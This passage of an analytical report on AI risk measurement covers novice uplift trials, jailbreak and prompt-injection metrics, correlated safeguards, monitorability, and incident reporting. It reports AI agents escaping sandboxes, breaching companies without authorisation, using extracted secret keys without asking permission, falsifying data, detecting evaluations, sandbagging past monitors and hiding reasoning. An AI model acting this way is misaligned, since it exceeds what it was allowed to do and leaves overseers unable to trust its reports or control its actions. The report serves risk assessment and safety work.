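Although the AI group did slightly worse on the core tasks, the analysts should still expect AI to raise the chance of success by more than half, and a doubling is still well within their range. With the larger trial, they would have expected almost no effect. The pooled result gives nearly the same estimate as the core result, but the analysts should use only one of them because both describe the same participants.

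The trial is much stronger evidence against very large effects. Anyone who assumed that mid-2025 AI makes a novice ten times as likely to succeed at such tasks would have to lower that estimate considerably.

### Written tests and laboratory work

AI models of the same generation did far better on the Virology Capabilities Test, a written test about solving practical laboratory problems. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leading model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on this test. Hong and colleagues chose their models partly for their scores on it.

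Zhang and colleagues then measured how much such models help novices with biology tasks on a computer. Ten people without a science background answered questions from written tests, alternating between working with AI and without it. Another 47 people, who had technical backgrounds and could program, worked on longer problems either with AI or without it. Novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than those without (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests with expert scores, they also beat experts who had only the internet.

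Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports a similar result for written laboratory plans. AISI found that non-experts using AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan as those using the internet.

Novices therefore gained about fourfold on written tests and perhaps 1.4-fold in the laboratory. Analysts cannot use the ratio of these figures as a general discount for written tests, because the first concerns correct answers and the second concerns weeks of physical work. The comparison shows that a high written score is not an estimate of a novice's chance of success in a laboratory. The smaller gain there is unexplained, and it does not mean that AI is useless for laboratory work.

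One possible reason is that laboratory work depends on manual skill and on recognising what healthy cells look like. Both groups in the bench trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The models also often gave participants wrong sequences and materials for the DNA task. The novices may also have used AI badly. In the computer study, AI models working alone often scored higher than novices who used them, and 40% of the AI group in the laboratory never uploaded a picture to a model. However, heavier users of AI were not significantly more successful at growing cells.

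Forecasts depend on what holds novices back. If it is manual skill, scores on written tests could keep rising with little effect on laboratory success. If it is poor use of AI, uplift could grow as people get more practice using it, even without a better model.

Models' scores on written tests have kept rising. Claude Mythos Preview scored 0.574 on the virology test, compared with 0.483 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.221 for experts, according to a summary of Anthropic's safety tests (*Section 2*). No laboratory trial with a 2026 model appears to be public.

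Other laboratory evidence is thinner. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein, five with AI and five without. On the first attempt, three people with AI succeeded and one without. The paper reports totals of four and three after a second attempt, but its description of the second attempts implies a total of only two without AI. Staff helped anyone who got stuck. Transformer quotes AISI as saying that internal studies found novices with AI can succeed at hard laboratory tasks. Without a comparison group, such successes do not measure uplift, because people may also succeed without AI. In the Cambridge trial, more than half of the people without AI grew cells.

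### Trials in which people write plans

For the most dangerous tasks, researchers ask people to write a plan and have experts grade it. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested an unreleased model for Amazon this way in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. They asked 527 non-experts to plan a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack. Some used only internet search, some used AI from the start, and others wrote a plan without AI and revised it with AI the next day. The graders did not know which plans involved AI.

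The researchers counted uplift as material only if it was statistically significant and at least 10% of the grading scale, for both new and revised plans. Only radiological plans met this standard. After Amazon added safeguards, a repeat test found no material uplift. Biological plans showed no material uplift, even though experts judged the instruction in 19% of the AI-assisted plans to be at expert level or above. AI can give expert-level instruction without improving the plan much if people can find similar information elsewhere.

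Such a strict rule makes false alarms rare but also makes real effects easier to miss. A developer can use the verdict to decide whether to add safeguards, but a modeller needs the size of the effect on each step and its margin of error, because "no material uplift" could mean no effect or a moderate one.

AI developers have rarely published such trials. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) found one such trial among seven developers. In that Anthropic trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon.

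Anthropic's 2026 tests of Claude Mythos Preview included two trials. In one, participants wrote a virology protocol, and graders counted its critical failures. People using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3, according to *Section 2*, compared with 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for the older Opus 4.5. Another summary, *Claude Mythos Preview*, gives 11.6 for people with only the internet. Nobody produced a complete protocol. The other trial used a catastrophic scenario, and graders judged no plan both highly uplifted and likely to succeed.

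The drop from 11.6 to 4.3 failures may matter more than the lack of complete protocols suggests. If, for illustration, one critical failure ruins a protocol and failures follow a Poisson distribution, the chance of a flawless protocol is about 0.001% with an average of 11.6 failures, 1.4% with 4.3, and 37% with 1. A small trial would record no successes at either of the first two levels, so modellers should track the number of failures as well as successes. But the newer of the two Opus models did worse, which suggests caution about small differences.

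### Cybersecurity trials

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial of hacking tasks that RAND ran for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. Half of the 157 participants had access to 2025 models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. The participants attempted three sequences of tasks, each representing a complete attack. Almost nobody finished the harder sequences, with or without AI, and the estimated uplift was generally not statistically significant. On the easiest sequence, AI raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with technical skills. Novices gained most on the first questions, which suggests that AI helped them more with getting started than with the later steps.

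Half of the participants with AI had at least one request refused. The results therefore reflect both the models' abilities and the effect of their safeguards, whereas the Cambridge trial used models with their filters removed.

Newer models had made the result out of date before RAND published it in May 2026. A month later, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reported running the same challenges with Claude Code, a tool that lets an AI model carry out tasks on a computer. Using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, Claude Code solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. Participants in the trial had been given eight hours. The prompts to Claude Code contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and people intervened only when a process got stuck.

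The second study had no human participants, no control group and nobody defending the targets, but it still changes what a risk model should measure. When a person only has to start the AI system, the system's own success rate is a better estimate for that step than the improvement in the person's skill. The old uplift ratio also becomes uninformative, because almost nobody completed the harder challenges without AI, and dividing by a number close to zero makes the ratio enormous and unstable.

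Competitions offer larger samples but weaker comparisons. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes a contest with 958 human teams and 120 teams using AI. The AI teams' solve rate was 3.2 times that of the human teams overall, but only 1.7 times among the top 5% of teams, according to Channel Insider's *Hack the Box*. Teams chose which type to register as, so part of the gap may reflect which teams chose to use AI. The company that runs the platform supplied the figures.

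The benefit also varies by task. EURECOM's *Decompiling the Synergy* (2025), a study of people figuring out how unfamiliar software works, found that AI raised novices' comprehension to expert level. Looking for security flaws was the worst use of AI, because false alarms reduced trust and performance. A modeller who applied the same uplift ratio to both tasks would misestimate the benefit for at least one of them.

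Researchers also can't reliably measure how much AI helps by asking people. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026), participants expected less of AI after using it in a contest. In the Cambridge laboratory, people with AI also found it less helpful as the weeks passed, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. Experts who have rarely used AI for a task may similarly overestimate its value.

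### A persuasion trial with real donations

Researchers can safely observe real behaviour when the behaviour is harmless. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, gave people £1 and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Before choosing how much to give, each person had a text conversation about donating with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 professional fundraisers, or had a text conversation about an unrelated topic. The fundraisers came from a firm that had raised money for the same charity for years.

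Compared with the unrelated conversation, the AI model raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the fundraisers raised it by 6.6 pence. The difference of 14.7 pence has a 95% interval of 11.3 to 18.1 pence, so the AI model's advantage is well established. The headline claim that it was more than three times as effective is less certain, because the fundraisers' own effect could plausibly be from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. If the difference stayed at 14.7 pence, the ratio could range from 2.3 to 11.

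In earlier experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues compared how well AI and elite debaters could change people's political opinions. AI moved opinions 4.6 percentage points further, even though the debaters had prepared in advance and could earn cash prizes. When the researchers limited AI to messages of human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it delivers. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, so a safeguard that slowed or shortened replies might reduce persuasion more than one that only removed errors.

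AI's effect on opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, the researchers could no longer detect an effect on a new donation. This fading matters a great deal for a risk model of election influence, but less for a model of fraud, where the victim has to pay only once.

The persuasion experiments compare AI with human persuaders, whereas an uplift trial compares people who have AI with people who don't. The experiments are most relevant to scenarios in which AI conducts the conversations itself, such as automated phishing. But the donation figure cannot be used directly as a probability of successful fraud, because giving part of an unexpected pound to a well-known charity is much easier than sending savings to a stranger.

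### From volunteers to attackers

The conditions of a trial can bias its result in either direction. In the Cambridge laboratory, Hong and colleagues supplied the equipment and materials, simplified some tasks and let participants attempt them separately. A real attacker would have to set up a laboratory and complete the whole sequence, so the trial's success rates probably overstate an attacker's chances. But participants also could not study at home or ask another person for help, and they had only eight weeks, while a determined attacker could spend years.

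These conditions affect both groups, so they may distort the absolute success rates more than the ratio between them. But the ratio can still change with the setting. For example, AI might help people more if they also had to choose and buy equipment, which the trial left out.

Volunteers also differ from attackers in ability and motivation. Trials with novices provide little information about how much AI helps trained scientists or state programmes, which may gain more because they can recognise wrong answers. Anthropic judged that its Mythos 5 model, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers, a group that none of these trials studied.

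Ethics limits how closely any trial can resemble the real danger. Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that a task must remain safe even if a novice makes a plausible mistake, and should be hard enough that few people succeed without AI. Their own task was too easy without AI. They doubt that such trials can ever be large enough for conventional statistical tests, and prefer to record in detail where people get stuck. These records can show which step of a risk model AI makes easier, but a modeller still needs numbers to estimate how much easier.

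Trials take months and AI models change faster, so researchers will rarely have a current result. They can keep an old result useful for longer by recording how the tested models scored on benchmarks. Each trial then provides a measured point on the curve relating benchmark scores to the chance of success, which experts otherwise estimate by judgement. The Cambridge trial provides such a point for mid-2025 models, but researchers would need a second bench trial with a much stronger model to measure the curve's slope.

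## Measurements of safeguards as control indicators

Benchmarks and uplift trials mostly estimate how much harm people could do with an AI system if nothing stopped them. Developers need key control indicators (KCIs) to find out whether safeguards remove enough of that harm, such as the 75% of added damage in the worked example of the criminal groups. Campos and colleagues divide KCIs into three families, one for each type of safeguard.

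| Family | What it measures | Example | What it changes in the risk model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment | How hard it is to steal the model, or for the model to leave its confines | Security level on a published scale of resistance to theft | How many attackers have a copy without safeguards, and how often the AI system can act outside its confines |
| Deployment | How often misuse gets past the safeguards of a released system | Score on a jailbreak test, or jailbroken interactions per month | How many attempts get useful help from AI, and how likely each step is to succeed |
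| Assurance | Positive evidence that a capable system will not cause harm | Share of the model's internal components that researchers can accurately explain | How likely the AI system is to start a harmful sequence itself |

A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI model to provide help its developer has trained it to refuse.

### Containment

Containment is hard to quantify. Campos and colleagues accept security levels where no continuous measure exists, provided that outsiders audit them. But a risk model could use a security level only after experts had estimated the yearly probability of theft at that level.

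OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the model's protection against theft qualitatively, listing safeguards such as encryption of saved copies and tighter access controls. OpenAI also required its strictest security safeguards for all work involving Astra and paused a significant number of workloads until they complied. The share of workloads that comply would be a simple containment indicator, but it would measure only whether the company applies its safeguards, not whether they work.

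Other tests measure more directly whether a model could escape containment. OpenAI tested whether its models could break through software similar to that in its own sandboxes, which restrict the files and networks a program can reach. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 10 of 22 targets and GPT-5.6 Sol on one. OpenAI surrounds this software with further barriers, so Astra's 45% success rate is not its chance of escaping. But the result shows that an unchanged safeguard can become less effective as models become more capable, so developers have to repeat containment tests for each new model. Containment had already failed in 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a hacking test.

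### Deployment

OpenAI measures how well its models resist jailbreaks by testing them on a fixed set of prompts with all safeguards outside the model switched off. The table gives the share of attacks in which the model refused to help.

| Type of request | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | 95% interval for GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk biology | 5.8% | 97.3% | 95.6–98.7% |
| Severe biology | 10.3% | 98.2% | 96.8–99.5% |
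| Hacking | 59.0% | 91.5% | 88.4–94.4% |

The comparison exaggerates the improvement because OpenAI used AI attackers to write prompts that would defeat its earlier models. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data, so the result is some evidence that Astra can also resist unfamiliar attacks. The intervals cover chance variation among prompts of this kind, but not the possibility that someone invents a better attack.

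SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested Astra with its safeguards on. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of harmless requests it allowed fell from 99% to 95.3%. A deployment KCI needs both numbers, since a system that refused everything would get a perfect score on the first. Neither refusal rate measures harm prevented, because the answers that get through vary in how dangerous they are.

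Developers also test how well AI agents resist prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a document or web page redirect the agent. In OpenAI's test, Astra resisted 99.79% of these attacks, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. When Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attacks, allowed up to 15 attempts in each scenario, the estimated chance that at least one succeeded was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

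The number of attempts matters a great deal for a risk model. With a failure rate of 0.21%, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once, assuming every attempt has the same chance of success.

### What zero failures show

Some safeguard tests find no failures at all. If each independent trial has a probability p of failure, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, testers set this chance to 5%:

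(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If a safeguard doesn't fail in 300 trials, its failure rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. If people made a million harmful attempts a year, as many as 10,000 could succeed. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure.

OpenAI ran a much larger test by replaying 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to its coding agent, Codex. An AI monitor rated how Astra handled them and never assigned the highest severity level, which is for behaviour that forms part of a broader harmful plan. By the 3/n rule, the rate of such behaviour on similar tasks is below about 1 in 18,000. But if the monitor detects only one case in ten, this limit is ten times higher, just as unreported attacks weaken the evidence from an incident count.

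A small test can also easily miss a rare failure. The system card reports that Astra attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs of AISI's supply-chain simulation when the instructions explicitly ruled out internet access. At that rate, a tester who ran 100 simulations would have a 67% chance of seeing no attacks. When the instructions did not mention internet access, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, so a limit calculated under one set of instructions may be far too low under another.

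The 3/n rule also assumes that every trial has the same chance of safeguard failure and that no trial affects the next. An adaptive attacker violates these assumptions by learning from each refusal and repeating whatever works. The safeguard may block thousands of attempts before someone finds a jailbreak, after which nearly every attempt may succeed, including attempts by people who copied it. Blocking every prompt on a fixed list is therefore weak evidence that a safeguard will stop such an attacker.

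Four private organisations that tested Astra found no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's severity criteria. OpenAI's own automated searches found new ones that produced help with hacking, and the company then added protections against them. These searches had access to the model's reasoning and to internal safeguard policies, which ordinary users cannot see. One part of the searches used about 200,000 hours of computing on a standard AI chip. The outside testers may have found none because OpenAI had already fixed the problems or because they searched less thoroughly.

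### How much effort safeguards withstand

Against an adaptive attacker, the work needed to find a jailbreak is more informative than the share of attempts that fail. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers two years of tests that began in November 2023, before Astra existed. AISI found universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of harmful requests, in every system it tested. The tested systems therefore differ in how long experts need to find a universal jailbreak, not in whether one exists. For biological misuse, finding one took minutes in one model and several hours, 40 times longer, in another released six months later.

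The 40-fold increase does not apply to the whole industry. According to the law firm CMS's summary of the report, the effectiveness of safeguards varied greatly with the developer, the type of request and whether anyone could download the model.

In a risk model, a longer search for a jailbreak mainly reduces the number of attackers who get help. If the search time rose from 10 minutes to 400, or nearly seven hours, many casual users would give up. But a criminal group that makes 200 attempts a year could search once and reuse the jailbreak, an average of two minutes per attempt. Modellers therefore need separate estimates for casual users and organised groups, even though both face the same safeguard.

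For models that anyone can download, the equivalent measure is how much work it takes to undo a safeguard by training the model further. In October 2026, AISI reported that removing dangerous material from the training data of downloadable protein models was effective and selective, but not necessarily durable against further training. Testing a model only as released would not reveal that weakness.

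### Safeguards that fail together

Developers usually combine several safeguards, such as a model trained to refuse and a separate filter that checks its answers. If each stops 90% of harmful requests and they fail independently, 10% of 10%, or 1%, get past both. If they always fail on the same requests, 10% get through, the same as with one safeguard.

When two safeguards each miss a share q of requests and their failures have a correlation ρ, the share that gets past both is

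q² + ρ × q × (1 − q)

| Correlation between failures | Share that gets past both | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 99% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 96.3% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 94.5% |
| 1 | 10% | 90% |

Even safeguards with a correlation of 0.3 let through nearly four times as much misuse as independent safeguards. Some correlation is likely, because a harmful request that appears harmless may get past both the model and the filter, particularly if the developer trained both on the same examples. For biological requests, OpenAI trains the model's refusals separately from its filters "to decorrelate our safeguards". This is a reason to expect less correlation, but it does not show how much remains.

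Testers can measure how much a model's refusals and a filter overlap by running the filter only on harmful requests that the model failed to refuse. If the model refuses 90% of harmful requests and the filter stops 90% of the rest, together they stop 99%. If the filter stops only half of the rest, together they stop 95%. Attackers can lower the combined rate because they keep looking for requests that get past both.

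### Assurance

Once an AI system is capable enough to cause serious harm, a capability test can no longer show that it is safe. Campos and colleagues argue that developers then need positive evidence that the system will not cause harm. In early 2025 they knew of no process that could provide strong assurance of this for large language models. Their example of an indicator, the share of a model's components that researchers can explain, would also need an argument that the unexplained components are harmless.

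The newest published numbers come mostly from behaviour tests, which offer weaker evidence. In the replayed Codex tasks, OpenAI's monitor flagged seriously harmful behaviour in 34 cases for GPT-6 Astra (0.063%) and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol (0.135%). In one case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it extracted a service's secret key and used it to read Slack messages without asking for permission. Modellers could use the drop of about half between the two models as a first estimate of how much less often Astra would start a harmful sequence in similar work. OpenAI considers the result more informative about internal use than external use.

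Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 runs for GPT-5.6 Sol. But in Apollo's tests, Astra's reasoning referred to being evaluated in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how much reasoning it was allowed. Because of this and the short testing period, Apollo did not regard the low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about how Astra would behave elsewhere.

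OpenAI tried to account for this awareness in the Codex test by excluding tasks in which either model's reasoning mentioned a test. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. This check works only if a model that suspects a test says so in its reasoning.

Developers can combine such evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use. Murray and colleagues point out that high confidence in the conclusion requires extremely high confidence in each supporting claim. If an argument depends on ten independent claims, each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is about 60%. They also warn that simple methods of combining claims often wrongly assume independence.

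### A control indicator that worsened

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was also OpenAI's first model to reach the Critical level of hacking ability, at which a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance. Monitorability, an important control indicator, had therefore worsened while capability rose.

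Monitorability is how reliably a monitor can detect misbehaviour from what it can see. One important source of evidence is the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. According to Gizmodo, a 2025 paper co-authored by OpenAI researchers called monitoring this reasoning valuable but "fragile". The system card gives several measurements relevant to monitorability.

| Measurement | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
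|---|---|---|
| Model follows instructions about how to write its reasoning, OpenAI's test | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Model follows instructions about how to write its reasoning, AISI's test | 48% | 93% |
| Time horizon for maths problems solved without written reasoning, AISI's test | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Reasoning monitor detects deliberate mistakes when the model has instructions to hide them | Nearly 100% | Below 11% |

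A model that can control what it writes could leave out the evidence a monitor needs, and one that can solve harder problems without writing out its reasoning has less need to reveal it. AISI did not test whether Astra evades monitors, and it warned that the maths result may be too high if the model had seen the problems in training.

OpenAI's evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which the model was told to evade monitoring. In one test, monitors that could also see the model's actions caught every successful attack on the decoy systems. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text. It reported that Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to respect security restrictions, and treats this behaviour, not monitoring, as the main protection.

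The decline still affects the rest of the risk model because it makes the risk indicators less reliable. When testers told Astra to do badly on coding tasks without being noticed, the first layer of OpenAI's production monitor caught only 2.1% of cases. OpenAI concluded that it would probably be unable to catch deliberate underperformance reliably. Analysts therefore have less reason to trust a low score on a dangerous-capability test.

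OpenAI had not established the cause. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts were alarmed by Astra's use of looped Transformers, a design that passes information through the same layers repeatedly. They worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the design so far that no one could read a model's reasoning. OpenAI was quite confident that design changes did not explain Astra's greater control over its reasoning. It said it would not accept further decline beyond "a limit" without new ways to show that its models behave well in unfamiliar situations. This has the form of a KCI threshold, but the statement did not include a number.

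### Why control indicators are less developed

In early 2025, Campos and colleagues noted a shortage of safeguards against the most consequential risks. Safeguards are also harder to measure than capabilities. A capability benchmark gives a model a fixed set of tasks, but attackers change their methods and developers keep repairing their safeguards, so a safeguard test result may be out of date within weeks even if the model stays the same.

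Outsiders can run many benchmarks on any public model, but they need the developer's help to test each layer of its safeguards. OpenAI told its outside testers which layer had blocked a request, information ordinary users do not get. Developers also have a good reason to publish less about safeguards, since the details could help attackers. OpenAI released only a summary of its internal safeguards report.

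Counting failures after release is difficult too. The number of jailbroken interactions per month includes only those the developer detects, so a better detector could raise the count even as the safeguards improved. Common standards would make comparisons easier, and OpenAI says it is working with other companies on a shared rating system for jailbreaks.

### One number or several

Campos and colleagues want a KCI threshold to summarise the combined effect of safeguards in a single number. A developer can then decide how much protection it needs before choosing which safeguards to use, and can see what each one contributes.

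The worked example shows the attraction. Suppose a share s of the added damage would come from criminals with a stolen copy, which has no safeguards, and deployment safeguards prevent a share d of the rest. The share of added damage that remains is

s + (1 − s) × (1 − d)

If nobody steals the model and d is 90%, 10% of the damage remains, which is well within the 25% tolerance. If stolen copies account for 20% of the damage (s = 20%), 28% remains, which exceeds the tolerance. The developer could meet the requirement by raising d to 94% or reducing s to 16%, but it would not see this choice if it scored security and filtering separately.

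But the result applies only to criminals who misuse the model. Better refusals do little to stop a model that acts harmfully on its own, and better monitoring of a model's reasoning offers no protection against a stolen copy. Because most of Astra's safety scores improved, their average could have risen even as its reasoning became harder to monitor. The combined figure also depends on how much the safeguards' failures overlap.

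A single number is therefore most useful within one scenario, where it clearly means the share of added damage prevented. Developers would still need to publish the separate measurements and the overlap they assumed, and to set a minimum for any safeguard whose failure the others could not offset.

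## Incident reports and records of use

Incident reports and records of use come from unplanned events, unlike safeguard tests, which developers run under conditions they choose. These records are closer than test results to the harm that a risk model predicts, but nobody designed them as measurements. An event appears in them only if someone noticed it, recognised AI's part in it and disclosed it.

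### What each source records

| Source | What it contains | What it mostly misses | Number of uses behind the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public databases | Events that reached the press or that someone submitted | Events that victims or companies keep quiet | Unknown |
| Developers' threat reports | Misuse that a developer detected and chose to describe | Undetected misuse, and misuse of other companies' models | Rarely published |
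| Usage logs | Recorded interactions with a system | Harm that follows elsewhere, and traffic nobody logs | Known to the developer |
| Insurance claims | Losses that policyholders claim for | Uninsured losses, and claims that don't mention AI | Policies known to the insurer |
| Mandatory reports | Events above a legal threshold | Less severe events and most near misses | Unknown to outsiders |

The AI Incident Database collects reports of harms and near misses. The MIT AI Incident Tracker classifies entries from that database, and the OECD's monitor gathers events from news coverage. One widely reported event can appear in all three, so analysts should not add their counts together.

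Public reports also leave out details that a risk model needs. The security company Manifold listed 59 incidents between July 2025 and September 2026 in which AI agents took harmful actions that their operators did not intend. According to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*, only 12% of the disclosures gave the exact AI model and version, and 24% fully explained the root cause. Analysts need to know the AI model to connect an incident to a benchmark score, and the cause to tell which step of a risk scenario the incident concerns.

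Threat reports describe attackers' methods in more depth. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) presents case studies, from seven areas of harm, of operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. But case studies of disrupted operations cannot show what share of operations escaped notice. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop also worried that developers publicise their successes but not their failures.

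Usage logs are the only source that also covers uses in which nothing went wrong, but they can have large gaps. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic did not run its bioweapon filters on its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. The setting that turned off blocking also turned off the recording of flags. About 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges. If one exchange in 100,000 deserved a flag (an invented rate), about 1,330 flags would be missing from the company's records.

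Insurance claims measure harm in money. However, *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) finds that general policies that do not mention AI cover most AI risk. Insurers may therefore record a loss caused by an AI agent as an ordinary cyber or liability claim.

### Legal duties to report

In July 2025, China and the EU were the only jurisdictions that required developers to report incidents involving general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California followed later that year with a law called SB 53. The table compares California's rules with the EU's. In the EU, the AI Act requires reporting, and a Code of Practice that developers can sign adds deadlines.

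| | EU | California |
|---|---|---|
| What developers must report | Events that lead, directly or indirectly, to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or breaches of fundamental rights obligations | Death or injury from a stolen model or from loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade controls |
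| Deadline for the first report | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other serious harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| Who receives it | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or another suitable authority for the 24-hour reports |
| What the public sees | No routine publication of individual reports | An anonymised yearly summary from 2027 |

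The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the AI Act leaves many of its terms vague or undefined, so the EU definition is open to much interpretation. The European Commission has published a reporting template for the most capable general-purpose models. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission makes clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. California sets a high threshold for catastrophic risk, at more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage.

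These differences affected the reporting of the best-known incident of 2026, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, OpenAI notified the EU, but California officials said the breach fell below their reporting threshold. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that EU law required a report in this case but may not in future ones. An indicator that counts incident reports would therefore include this breach in the EU but not in California.

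In October 2026, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that an official is designing the process and that three federal agencies have published voluntary practices. *US requires AI companies to report incidents* (UA.News, citing Axios) found no mention of how the government would monitor compliance or punish violations. Australia agreed in November to consider mandatory reporting, after an OpenAI agent gained access to government data in June. OpenAI learned of this in August but didn't tell the government until mid-September, according to *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents* (UA.News). At the end of November, *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) still described companies as deciding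 how, when and what to report.

Regulators also receive reports of AI incidents under older laws. *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator* (Townsend, 2026) describes a case reported to Spain's data protection agency in which an AI agent allegedly logged in, found a flaw and accessed personal data. An incident count based only on reports under AI laws would miss such a case.

New reporting duties also make trends harder to interpret. If the share of incidents that companies report rises from 20% to 60%, the reported count triples even if the number of actual incidents stays the same. Analysts therefore need to estimate the reporting share separately for the periods before and after a new law.

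### From a count to a rate

An incident count can rise because people use AI more or document more of the incidents, even if AI is no more dangerous per use. RiskLens, a research tool discussed below, draws on AIAAIC, a public incident collection. The RiskLens dataset has 346 incidents for the 18 months to October 2024 and 1,688 for the following 20 months, a rise from 19 to 84 a month. If AI use had tripled and the share of incidents that people documented had risen by half (both figures are invented), the count would have grown 4.5-fold with no change in danger per use, slightly more than it actually did. Counts also depend on how researchers collect data. The number of AI products in the same dataset fell from 538 a month to 38, although companies certainly did not come close to ending product launches.

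Recent counts are also too low because disclosure takes time. In Manifold's list, the median time from an incident's first action to its disclosure was 70 days. Suppose the delays follow an exponential curve with that median, and incidents happen at a steady rate. The share of the last 90 days' incidents that companies have already disclosed is then

1 − (1 − e^(−90c)) / (90c), with c = ln 2 / 70

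This is about 34%, so four known incidents in the latest quarter would suggest nearly 12 in total. This correction is still too small, because the median covers only incidents that somebody eventually disclosed.

Victims often do not notice an incident. India's cybersecurity agency received several disclosures from AI developers whose systems had gained access to Indian organisations. The Indian Express' *IT, finance firms among targets of rogue Anthropic, OpenAI agents* reports that none of these organisations had detected the access themselves. The number of known incidents therefore depends heavily on how thoroughly developers search their own records.

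Selective reporting can bias the recorded success rate of attacks as well as their number. *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (The Hacker News, December 2026) described an AI agent that tried to steal cloud credentials. The AI search company Perplexity blocked it, but related attacks reportedly obtained credentials at two other companies. Two of the three known attacks therefore reportedly succeeded, but the true success rate would be lower if other targets blocked similar attacks without reporting them.

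#### Was AI responsible?

Investigators may not know at first that AI was involved in a breach, even a well-documented one. WorkOS, a software company, noticed unusual activity on 30 October 2026 and disclosed the breach on 2 November. It attributed the breach to an AI agent only after a researcher came forward, according to Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS AI Agent Escaped Sandbox, Pulled Customer Data* (2026). The agent had escaped from his test environment. If he had not come forward, analysts might have recorded the breach as an ordinary break-in. The agent ran on ARTEX, a hacking tool that attackers have also used deliberately, including against South Korean banks. Unlike the bank attacks, which are evidence about the number of criminal attempts, the WorkOS breach is evidence about how well testers contain their agents.

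Other claims are too weak to change a number in a risk model. In November 2026, a former US intelligence hacker said on television that more than 30 types of AI agent had broken into a client's network, stolen data and encrypted its files within 14 minutes. Bureau of AI's *AI agent swarm reportedly bypassed MFA, stole data* notes that nobody has independently verified the account and that the company remains unnamed. Analysts could use the story as a scenario to examine, but they should not count it as an incident without better evidence.

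AI can also be involved in an incident without causing the harm. SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits* describes self-spreading malware that abused the settings files of AI coding assistants. AI tools were part of what the attackers exploited, but they did not necessarily carry out the attack.

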